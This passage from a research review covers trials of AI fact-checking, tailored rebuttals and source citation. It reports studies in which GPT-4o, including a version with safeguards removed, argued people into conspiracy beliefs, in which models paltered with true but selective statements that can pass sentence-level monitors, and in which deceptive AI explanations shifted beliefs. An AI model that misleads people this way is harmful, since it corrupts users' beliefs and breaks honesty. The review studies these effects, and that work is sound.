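If the simulation predicts an average improvement of 12 points overall and 11 in the subset, but the real people in the subset improve by 4, the simulation is 7 points too high in the subset, so the corrected overall estimate is 12 minus 7, or 5. Under stated assumptions about sampling, this correction removes the model's bias. The gain in precision has been small so far. In one study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

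## Fact-checking: verdicts and tailored rebuttals

A fact-check can be a short verdict or a tailored rebuttal, which answers the user's own reasons. Trials with people show that both can change beliefs substantially, in the wrong direction as well as the right one.

### Short verdicts

An early trial of AI verdicts found no benefit. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. When a ChatGPT 3.5 verdict appeared under every headline, belief discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower than without any checks, a difference that could be due to chance. With human-written checks, it was 18 points higher than without any, mostly because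 readers believed more of the true headlines.

This was not a fair comparison of AI and human fact-checkers, though. The human-written checks were all correct, while ChatGPT gave the right verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, labelled 4 of them false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13. The human-written checks also included whether the publisher was reliable, and the people who saw them took part about a year after everyone else.

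ChatGPT's errors and hedges made people's beliefs less accurate. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines on which it hedged rose by about 9 points. With so few headlines, the exact sizes of these effects could depend heavily on the headlines' content. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that the model did worse on the true headlines because they were more recent, and so less likely to appear in its training data.

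Chatbots that search the web get far more verdicts right. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 about each one, and then rated it again. The chatbot had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, and gave the right verdict on 80–91% of headlines, depending on the version and whether the headline was true. Participants' trust generally followed the verdict, even when it was wrong.

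| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot said "true" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot said "false" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, and the chatbot said "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, and the chatbot said "false" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot said "true" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, and the chatbot said "unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

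When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. Wrong verdicts swayed people somewhat less when the headline was false. Everyone in these experiments used a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from looking at the headline a second time, but that can hardly explain why trust rose or fell depending on the verdict.

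The two studies found opposite effects when an AI expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT's hedges raised belief in false headlines, while an "unverifiable" from the newer chatbots lowered trust in them. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT 3.5 often began its hedges with "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support for the headline, whereas "unverifiable" sounds more like a warning. An honest expression of uncertainty can apparently raise or lower belief, so developers should test the wording on readers before relying on it.

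### Verdicts on social media

Most people who ask an AI for a verdict do so outside experiments. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot on the platform, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

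Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Renault and colleagues also gave 100 posts to human fact-checkers. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, but the fact-checkers matched one another only 64.0% of the time, so a mismatch with a fact-checker doesn't necessarily mean the bot was wrong. Wack and Warren quote figures from what appears to be another version of the study, with 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with the fact-checkers (57.9%) nearly as often as they agreed with one another (59.3%). The posts people ask about seem to be less clear-cut than the headlines researchers choose for experiments, and many have no undisputed answer to score the bot against.

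Chatbots still make errors that matter even when the answer is clear. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots, tested in January 2026 on ten provably false claims from the news, repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Those models are now almost a year old, and ten claims are a small sample. Breaking news is especially hard, because reliable reports may not exist yet when users start asking. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes this problem during a conflict in which AI-generated footage and recycled war videos were spreading on X.

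Despite these errors, AI verdicts seem to help on average. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from the bots made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. However, participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

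A verdict can also confirm a claim, which traditional fact-checkers seldom do. Wack and Warren studied 19,042 posts that X users had questioned and that Grok had then called true or false. Grok called 51.4% of them true. Grok can be wrong, but Perplexity's model, given a sample of the same posts, agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. People who doubt a post are therefore about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false. Yet the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes reach a verdict of true or mostly true in only 11% and 29% of their articles, respectively. Correcting only falsehoods has another drawback. In an earlier experiment that Wack and Warren cite, labels on some false headlines made readers think the unlabelled ones were more accurate.

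### Notes that readers find helpful

X runs a system called Community Notes, in which users write short notes on posts they consider misleading and other users rate the notes. The system scores a note highly if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, and shows the note under the post if its score is high enough. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to write notes. According to the news outlet Indicator, the AI-written share of notes rated helpful rose from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026.

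For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one of these programs and ran it on the live platform for three months. It searched the web and X and wrote a note if it found enough evidence. The researchers compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. Left-leaning raters showed nearly the same preference, but among right-leaning raters the difference was only about 0.01.

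The AI notes did worse by X's own standard: X showed 13.1% of them under the post, compared with 18.0% of human notes. Timing explains part of the gap. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings, and the scoring formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human notes, 0.21 to 0.18.

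None of these figures measures whether readers ended up with more accurate beliefs, because a helpfulness rating records only what someone thinks of a note. Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced, but a note can be neutral in tone, link to a respectable source and still be wrong. Agreement across party lines makes partisan favouritism less likely, but both sides can share the same mistake. The same problem arises when developers train models on people's ratings.

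### How a tailored rebuttal works

A short verdict gives everyone the same answer, but people who believe the same false claim often have different reasons for believing it. In Rabb, Levontin and colleagues' *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, participants explained why they accepted the theory that Jews are deliberately replacing white Christians. Of all the claims they offered in support, 60% were each made by only one participant. A standard leaflet could not answer most of these claims.

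In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, introduced a procedure that most later studies have adapted:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory that they believe and the evidence that convinces them.
2. A language model condenses this into one statement, and the participant rates their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
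3. The model receives the participant's reasons and rating, along with an instruction to talk them out of the belief.
4. The two exchange messages for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
5. The participant rates the same statement again.

The model can tailor its rebuttal to a person's reason for doubting a claim. If someone doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave, for example, the model can reply that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out.

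In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo than among people who discussed a neutral topic with it. The difference was about a fifth of their initial belief. Of those who discussed their theory, 27.4% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of those who discussed a neutral topic. A second experiment with 2,286 recruits, most of whom qualified as believers, found a difference of 12.3 points. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview became less sure of it, though by only about 6 points.

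Costello and colleagues questioned the participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found that the change in belief had lasted, with no significant shift since the end of the conversation. Rabb and colleagues found that the effect lasted less well for antisemitic theories, estimating that 49% of it remained after about a month. But they attribute most of the decline to the comparison group, whose belief had fallen on its own. Average belief among people who had talked to the debunking AI fell from 82.3 to 67.4 immediately afterwards and had risen only to 70.3 a month later.

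The experiment by Rabb and colleagues also comes close to directly comparing a bare verdict with a rebuttal. Of its 1,224 participants, some had a debunking conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some discussed working from home with it, and some only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation and by 9.3 points more than the statement, so the statement alone achieved a bit less than a third of the debunking conversation's effect. The statement was blunter than a typical fact-check, which would give at least some evidence.

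### Which parts of the rebuttal matter

Unlike a leaflet, a conversation with an AI is long and polite and responds to objections, and people may think of the AI as neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed or changed these features one at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 with 1,290 people, and the second used GPT-5.2 with 903. All participants initially rated their theory at 50 or higher.

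| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Full rebuttal | 10.9 |
| Instruction to inform, with no aim to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Advance notice that the AI would try to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
| Presentation as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Rated statement without the person's own evidence in it | 13.3 |
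| First rating before the person set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Full rebuttal | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The only change that clearly weakened the rebuttal was instructing the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Belief then fell by just 3.8 points, about a third of the usual amount. The model still told people that the theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of the 9/11 attacks. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The drop in belief was still statistically distinguishable from zero, so emotional appeals and a flat denial may slightly reduce belief.

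The first experiment was too small to reliably detect differences of less than 6 or 7 points among the other versions, and that is more than half of the full effect. Telling people about the AI's persuasive aim, for instance, might weaken the rebuttal by 2 points or not at all. The single message retained an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. A large change in belief doesn't require a back-and-forth, but one may add to the effect.

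Analysis of the conversations supports the same conclusion. Belief fell more when the AI's first message relied more on contrary evidence and alternative explanations, or on sources and expert consensus. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy were not clearly associated with larger changes. This evidence is weaker than the experimental comparison, because a model may cite more evidence when more exists, and people may abandon a theory more easily when there is plenty of evidence against it. The experiments don't isolate the effect of facts either, because the instruction that removed facts also removed sources and logical arguments.

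It is also unclear how much the tailoring contributes. Even the single message addressed each person's own theory and reasons, and no version gave the same well-written rebuttal to everyone who held the same theory. A good static page about the moon landings that covers the flag, the shadows and the missing stars might work nearly as well for many doubters. An assistant's main advantage could then be finding the right paragraph quickly.

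### Distrust of the AI

If people are persuaded mainly by evidence, their opinion of the AI should matter less, and the results mostly support this. Pooling three experiments, *Just the Facts* found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those well below average in trust lowered their belief by 10.7 points relative to a comparison group. He and colleagues likewise found that their chatbots' political leaning made little difference. People could usually tell which way a chatbot leaned but followed its verdicts anyway. The main exception was that a chatbot with the opposite leaning to the reader's was less effective at raising trust in true headlines that the reader found uncomfortable. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, even suggests that an AI label can be an advantage, although engaging with a post is different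 from believing it.

An explicit warning has a larger effect. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits make a country poorer. Each person discussed one of these views with ChatGPT, which was told to argue for the economists' position and stay truthful. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

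Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86, which is 28% less. Complete reversals, in which people dropped the misconception or switched to the opposing statement, occurred in 34.4% of cases without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one. The transcripts show that people who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more, so they hadn't lost interest.

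A warning that makes people argue with an AI would be useful if the AI were wrong, but in this experiment the AI always defended the expert consensus, which the researchers counted as correct. The experiment therefore can't show whether the warning made people more critical or only more stubborn. To improve discernment, the warning would have to weaken false arguments more than true ones, rather than weaken both equally.

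The tailored rebuttals of conspiracy theories have the same limitation. The AI always argued against the theory, and nearly all the theories were false, so a model that was merely persuasive would have produced the same results as one whose arguments worked because they were true.

### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by having an AI argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. In three experiments with 2,724 Americans, each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued against the theory or one that argued for it. Because everyone started near the middle, belief had about as much room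 to rise as to fall.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed the safeguards against harmful requests. Arguing against the theories lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for them raised it by 13.7. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99. The standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, had almost the same effects, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. It promoted the theories as readily as the altered model did.

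People also preferred the version that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking version, and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before. They found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. They considered the two versions about equally unbiased. The preference may be partly because participants had picked theories they found somewhat plausible, so the promoting AI agreed with them and the debunking AI did not. A company that chose between these two assistants by asking users which one argued better would choose the one that misled them.

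Truth did have some advantage at the extremes, as debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for promotion. False beliefs from the experiment were also easy to correct. The researchers told participants that the promoting AI had misled them, and a second conversation then rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Outside the laboratory, though, people misled by an assistant don't usually get a second conversation that lists its errors.

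### True statements that mislead

In the third experiment, both versions of the standard GPT-4o had one added instruction, to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking remained about as effective, lowering belief by 11.2 points, but promotion raised belief by only 4.8 points, down from 11.9.

| GPT-4o version | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory |
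|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Standard | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Standard, with the instruction to be accurate | 11.2 | 4.8 |

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was meant to promote a theory, it failed to make the case. It often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts, and people in these conversations became 14.4 points less convinced. When the model did keep promoting the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction. So for the theories that people chose, requiring accuracy favoured the better-supported side.

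However, belief in the theories still rose with the instruction. An automated check rated the promoting AI's claims at 90 out of 100 for accuracy on average, nearly the same as the debunking AI's 91. Even in the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment and 8.2 in the third. The model could pick out suggestive facts and omit the context that would have explained them, a tactic psychologists call paltering. For example, someone could argue that surgical masks are useless by correctly reporting that they leak at the edges and let through 40% or more of fine particles, without adding that an uncovered face stops none.

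Paltering, or misleading with true statements, is hard to catch because a fact-checker who examines each sentence separately will pass them all, and an automated monitor might too. Links to sources don't solve the problem if every link supports its sentence and the misleading part is what the reply leaves out. To test for paltering, a checker has to compare the reply with the evidence as a whole and ask whether a well-informed person would have left out the same things.

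A false verdict can do more harm when it comes with a false explanation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate 20 headlines on a five-point scale before and after AI feedback. Some saw only a label, "this is true" or "this is false", and others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an early model, wrote the explanations, some of which justified the wrong answer. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points.

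Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because readers can usually tell true headlines from false ones to some extent, so an honest explanation often pushes them towards a view they already lean to, which leaves less room for movement. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They had also selected the most relevant explanations from a larger set, so ordinary AI errors may be less convincing. The evidence for a difference between a bare label and an explanation is stronger.

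People were less influenced by explanations that didn't support their conclusion, but a high score on a test of reflective thinking gave no significant protection. Readers who don't know that a premise is false will find it difficult to reject a valid argument based on it, however carefully they think.

### When fact-checking helps and when it harms

Since people tend to follow a verdict whether it is right or wrong, its value depends heavily on how often it is right. The first experiment by He and colleagues gives a rough idea of how accurate an assistant has to be. If *a* is the share of verdicts that are correct, then the gap between trust in true and false headlines changes by:

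> *a* × (0.93 + 0.78) − (1 − *a*) × (0.96 + 0.45)

At 90% accuracy the gap widens by about 1.4 points on the five-point scale, and at 80% by about 1.1. It stops widening only when accuracy falls to 45%. These estimates leave out "unverifiable" verdicts and assume that the assistant is equally accurate on true and false headlines and that people would respond to its errors on other headlines as they did on these. Still, an assistant that searches the web is well over 45% accurate on ordinary political news, so readers without strong knowledge of the subject usually do better by asking it than by guessing.

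The average doesn't describe what happens to someone who asks about a claim the assistant has wrong. He and colleagues found that their chatbots gave very consistent verdicts on the same headline across users. People who ask the same chatbot may therefore all come away with the same mistake, whereas asking different friends would produce a variety of mistakes, some of which would cancel out. People who were right to begin with have the most to lose, since agreeing with the chatbot then means a harmful reversal.

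An assistant's accuracy depends on the evidence it can find. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that supplying selected evidence improved the results of 15 models tested on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The AI-written notes that Li and Bakker tested had a clear advantage over human notes on medical claims and conspiracy theories, for which good sources exist, but little or none on posts about AI-generated content. A verdict on last night's explosion or a new video deserves much less confidence than one on vaccines, and users will have trouble seeing the difference if an assistant sounds equally sure of both.

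These trials also leave open whether people who get used to asking for verdicts become worse at judging claims alone, which matters most when the assistant is wrong. Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments are mildly encouraging, because people who had discussed one conspiracy theory also became about 3 points less inclined to believe other well-known ones. But a general drop in belief could come from suspicion as easily as from better reasoning.

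There is much less research on claims that the evidence hasn't settled. The work on economic misconceptions comes closest, but even there the researchers could score people against a broad expert consensus. On the posts from X, trained fact-checkers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. When agreement is that low, a one-word verdict hides the disagreement, and a rebuttal that argues for one side may persuade people of more than the evidence supports. It is better for a fact-check in such cases to say that the evidence is mixed and explain what would settle the question than to call the claim true or false.

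An instruction to be accurate offers the least protection on questions of value. An assistant could persuade someone to support or oppose compulsory masks on buses using only correct statements about filtration, cost and discomfort, by choosing which ones to mention. It can legitimately check the facts that people cite on each side, but it is campaigning if it also rebuts the user's position as it would rebut the belief that the moon landings were faked.

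## Source-tracing: showing where a claim comes from

People tend to follow an AI's verdict whether it is right or wrong, partly because they have little else to judge by. An assistant that traces sources gives them a way to check it. Trials have found that this can help people catch an AI's mistakes, but only if the sources are good. It seems to help most when people read the sources, which most people don't do.

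### Links, passages and guided checks

"Citing sources" can mean three things, and each leaves the user a different amount of checking to do. The simplest is attaching links, which chatbots now do in most replies about the news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models told to cite their sources included at least one link in 84.7–98.3% of their answers, but how often a model cited sources was only weakly related to its accuracy. To check a linked reply, the user has to open the page, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports what the assistant wrote.

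An assistant can show the passage that supports each statement so that the user doesn't have to find it. In one design from *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), clicking on a citation opens a panel with excerpts from the cited page. For the mask claim, the panel might contain the sentence in which Tomkins and colleagues report how many particles a well-fitting cotton mask stopped. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) applies the same idea to data analysis by letting users hover over an AI's statement about how visitors used a website to see the calculation behind it. In two online experiments, this made users' judgments more sensitive to whether the evidence supported the statement.

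People seem to judge AI answers better when they see the source's own words than when they read an AI's explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people judge AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third against an AI-written explanation. People with the paragraphs worked faster than people with the full article and judged about as accurately. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more of the wrong answers.

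According to one article, feeding predators had cut attacks on grouse nests from 53% to 22%, while the false answer was a 35% rise in breeding success. A reader shown the right paragraph can see that the numbers don't match, but a fluent justification can hide this. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. There were also early signs that the full article works better for complicated answers, because three paragraphs may leave out something important.

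A passage can show that a source supports a statement, but not that the source is trustworthy. To help users judge trustworthiness, an assistant can guide them in checking who is behind the source, who funds it and what others say about it.

### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what others say about it. The idea comes from studies of professional fact-checkers, which *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reviews. In these studies, fact-checkers consulted outside references and did much better than novices, who read more deeply within the page.

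Suppose someone finds an article claiming that surgical masks are useless on the website of an invented "Institute for Breathing Science". A careful reader who stays on the page might check the institute's credentials, footnotes and "About us" section, all of which the institute wrote itself. A lateral reader opens a new tab and searches for the institute's name. They might learn that a company selling cloth masks funds it, and then look for independent measurements before deciding whether to read the article.

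Teachers often use a version of lateral reading called SIFT (stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context). According to Churina and colleagues' review, explicit teaching makes students use lateral reading more and judge sources more accurately. But students still rely on weak signs of credibility afterwards and need more help judging a source's expertise. The benefits of information-literacy lessons in general also fade without reinforcement.

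Just telling people to look something up can backfire. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, people got better at telling true news from false when they could see the full article or information about its source. But encouraging them to search online raised their belief in false and misleading news as well as true news. One likely reason is that searching for a false claim's wording brings up pages that repeat it. Lateral readers avoid some of this problem by searching for the source instead of the claim.

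### Explanations and sources compared

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on links in AI replies. The researchers gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply that the researchers had prepared in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity and presented as coming from an AI called "Theta". The reply was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links, and each participant saw all eight combinations once. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves.

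| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, by 11.0 points when it was right and 4.6 when it was wrong. Links without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. The difference between those two effects of links was statistically significant, but the rise for right answers alone was not. Most chatbots explain their answers, so comparing explanations with and without links is more realistic. Adding links to explanations raised agreement with right answers by only 1.7 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones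 by 5.9.

Theta was wrong half the time, far more often than a current assistant would be on questions like these. The researchers had also picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which is why participants found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of the questions right with explanations and links, but 69% with links alone. Links alone would lead to more right answers only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. So leaving out the explanation protects people best against an AI's errors, but lowers their overall accuracy when errors are rare.

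Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Overall, people opened a link in 26% of the cases where one was available. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open them and 19.5% when replies had no links. Reading a source helped, but nearly two-thirds of the people who opened one still gave the wrong answer. They also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.11 minutes against 1.08.

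### Citations as a badge of authority

All of the links in that experiment led to real and relevant pages, but Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also tested random citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, people questioned a chatbot whose replies came with zero, one or five citations. They trusted replies with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the replies less.

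Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found the same thing in a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to questions on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its search results. Adding reference links raised participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Both rose about as much when the references were broken or invented as when they were valid. Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree.

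These two experiments measured trust, not whether people ended up believing true things. Still, a developer who judged citations by how much users trusted them would have no reason to make sure they were real.

### How often people open links

How well links work as evidence depends partly on how many people open them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine chatbots. Although asked to evaluate the answers' accuracy, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references in every system. They checked ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. They were mostly very satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with poor references. The sample is tiny, but the result is close to the 26% in the experiment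 by Kim and colleagues. In a separate study by Kim's team, 16 people thinking aloud on a video call checked sources 64% of the time, which suggests that people check more when a researcher is watching.

The best field evidence comes from search engines. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) used a browser extension to record the ordinary Google searches of 770 Americans for two weeks. For about half of them, the extension also removed the AI Overviews. In searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked through to other websites an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. 72% of these searches ended without a visit to any outside page when the overview was visible, compared with 54% when it was hidden.

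The 0.38 figure includes every unpaid click to an outside site, even clicks on ordinary search results, so people must have opened the overviews' own sources less often than that. Many of the searches were probably not attempts to check a claim, and someone worried about a disputed claim may look further. Still, the summary seems to have replaced reading for many users, and removing it did not make them less satisfied with their searches.

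### Do sources help only when people read them?

Sources may improve judgment when people open them and find something relevant, and otherwise just make an answer look authoritative. This would reconcile the findings, and it fits both the lower trust among people who checked citations and the higher accuracy of people who opened Theta's links. But in both cases people chose whether to check. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, and those who checked citations may already have been suspicious.

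The results for people who opened no links fit less well. When Theta was wrong, links raised people's accuracy by 7.9 points, averaged over replies with and without explanations. People opened links in only a quarter of these cases. If they would otherwise have scored the same as everyone else, opening links accounts for about 4.4 points of the gain, and the other 3.5 came from people who opened none. Those 3.5 points could be due to chance. The link addresses themselves may also have given people a clue, or the people who opened links may have been likely to do worse than average without them.

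Li and Aral's results also complicate the explanation. Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, yet they trusted broken and invented references as much as valid ones. Some may have clicked without reading closely, or clicked too few links to notice the problem. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the answer's accuracy and its sources' relevance separately, and require a randomly chosen group to read the sources, which none of these experiments did in full.

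Developers don't need to wait for such a trial. Most people won't open a link, so it is safer to put the supporting passage in the reply itself and to check that it supports the statement.

### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant could go further and show the evidence without the verdict. Abayomi Baiyere and colleagues tested this approach in *Fake News and True News Assessment* (2025), calling the material "discursive evidence". In three online experiments, Americans judged true and false news claims with or without it. Some saw curated evidence, a fact-checking site's summary with the final rating removed. Others saw uncurated evidence, the raw results of a web search for the claim.

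Good evidence improved judgments of both true and false claims, so the improvement did not come from people growing more suspicious in general. Smith School of Business, where Baiyere works, puts the gain in accuracy at 6–7 percentage points, which is modest but useful, and reports that people updated their views even when the evidence went against their politics.

The third experiment sorted evidence into items that bore directly on whether the claim was true, items that were merely on the same topic, and irrelevant items. Evidence from the last two groups could shift belief in the same direction for all claims, for example improving judgments of false claims while making judgments of true ones worse. Raw search results worked better if people had first unscrambled words to do with truth and lies, a task meant to put them in a critical frame of mind. *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation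 Work?*, an article in the school's magazine, reports that good evidence helped only in combination with this exercise, but the paper's abstract reports that strong evidence helped in general.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from leaving out the verdict, because a fact-checker who has concluded that a claim is false will usually write a summary that makes this obvious, even without the rating. Readers of the curated evidence may have followed an implied verdict instead of judging the claim themselves.

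### Althea and what people keep

The trial of Althea, an AI fact-checking system, asked whether people who get help with sources can later manage without it. Churina and colleagues recruited 961 Americans to judge claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. There were four conditions:

- In Summary, people read Althea's suggested verdict and its supporting sources.
- In Exploratory, they chose among tools that showed a source's political leaning and record for accuracy, existing fact-checks, evidence on parts of the claim, and the best arguments on each side.
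- In Self-search, they checked the claim themselves, using whatever websites or tools they normally would.
- In Random News, they read unrelated articles.

Ten days later, participants judged claims without Althea, including some that were new to everyone. The new claims tested unassisted transfer, meaning how well people judge new claims after they stop using the assistant.

| Condition | Correct right after the task | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
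|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |
| Random News | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Both versions of Althea helped a great deal at first, and equally. After ten days most of the advantage had gone even on the claims that people had checked with it, and on new claims they did no better than people who had read unrelated news. Choosing the tools and exploring the evidence made no difference to accuracy, although people in the Exploratory condition kept up more of their checking habits. (The paper first describes Exploratory as withholding a verdict but later says that participants received one after reviewing the evidence, so it may not have differed from Summary as much as the researchers intended.)

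The finding that Althea's benefits didn't carry over is fairly solid, because the researchers randomly assigned people to Summary, Exploratory and Random News. The Self-search result is less solid. The researchers added that condition later with separate recruits, and only 45.8% of them came back after ten days, compared with 67–75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been more diligent. In the researchers' worst-case estimate, Self-search still does better than Althea, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

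The Self-search group's success has other possible explanations. Its participants both practised and took the final test without Althea, while the other two groups lost a tool they had practised with. The researchers also didn't record which sites the Self-search group used. Some participants may have asked a chatbot the first time, and some may have searched again during the second survey. Any who did search again had at least kept the habit, which is part of what lateral reading lessons aim for.

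Self-search also did better in the Althea trial than expected from studies in which searching raised belief in false news. This is probably in part because professional fact-checkers had already judged nearly all of the trial's claims, so a few minutes of searching could turn up a reliable answer, which is often not possible for breaking news.

### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

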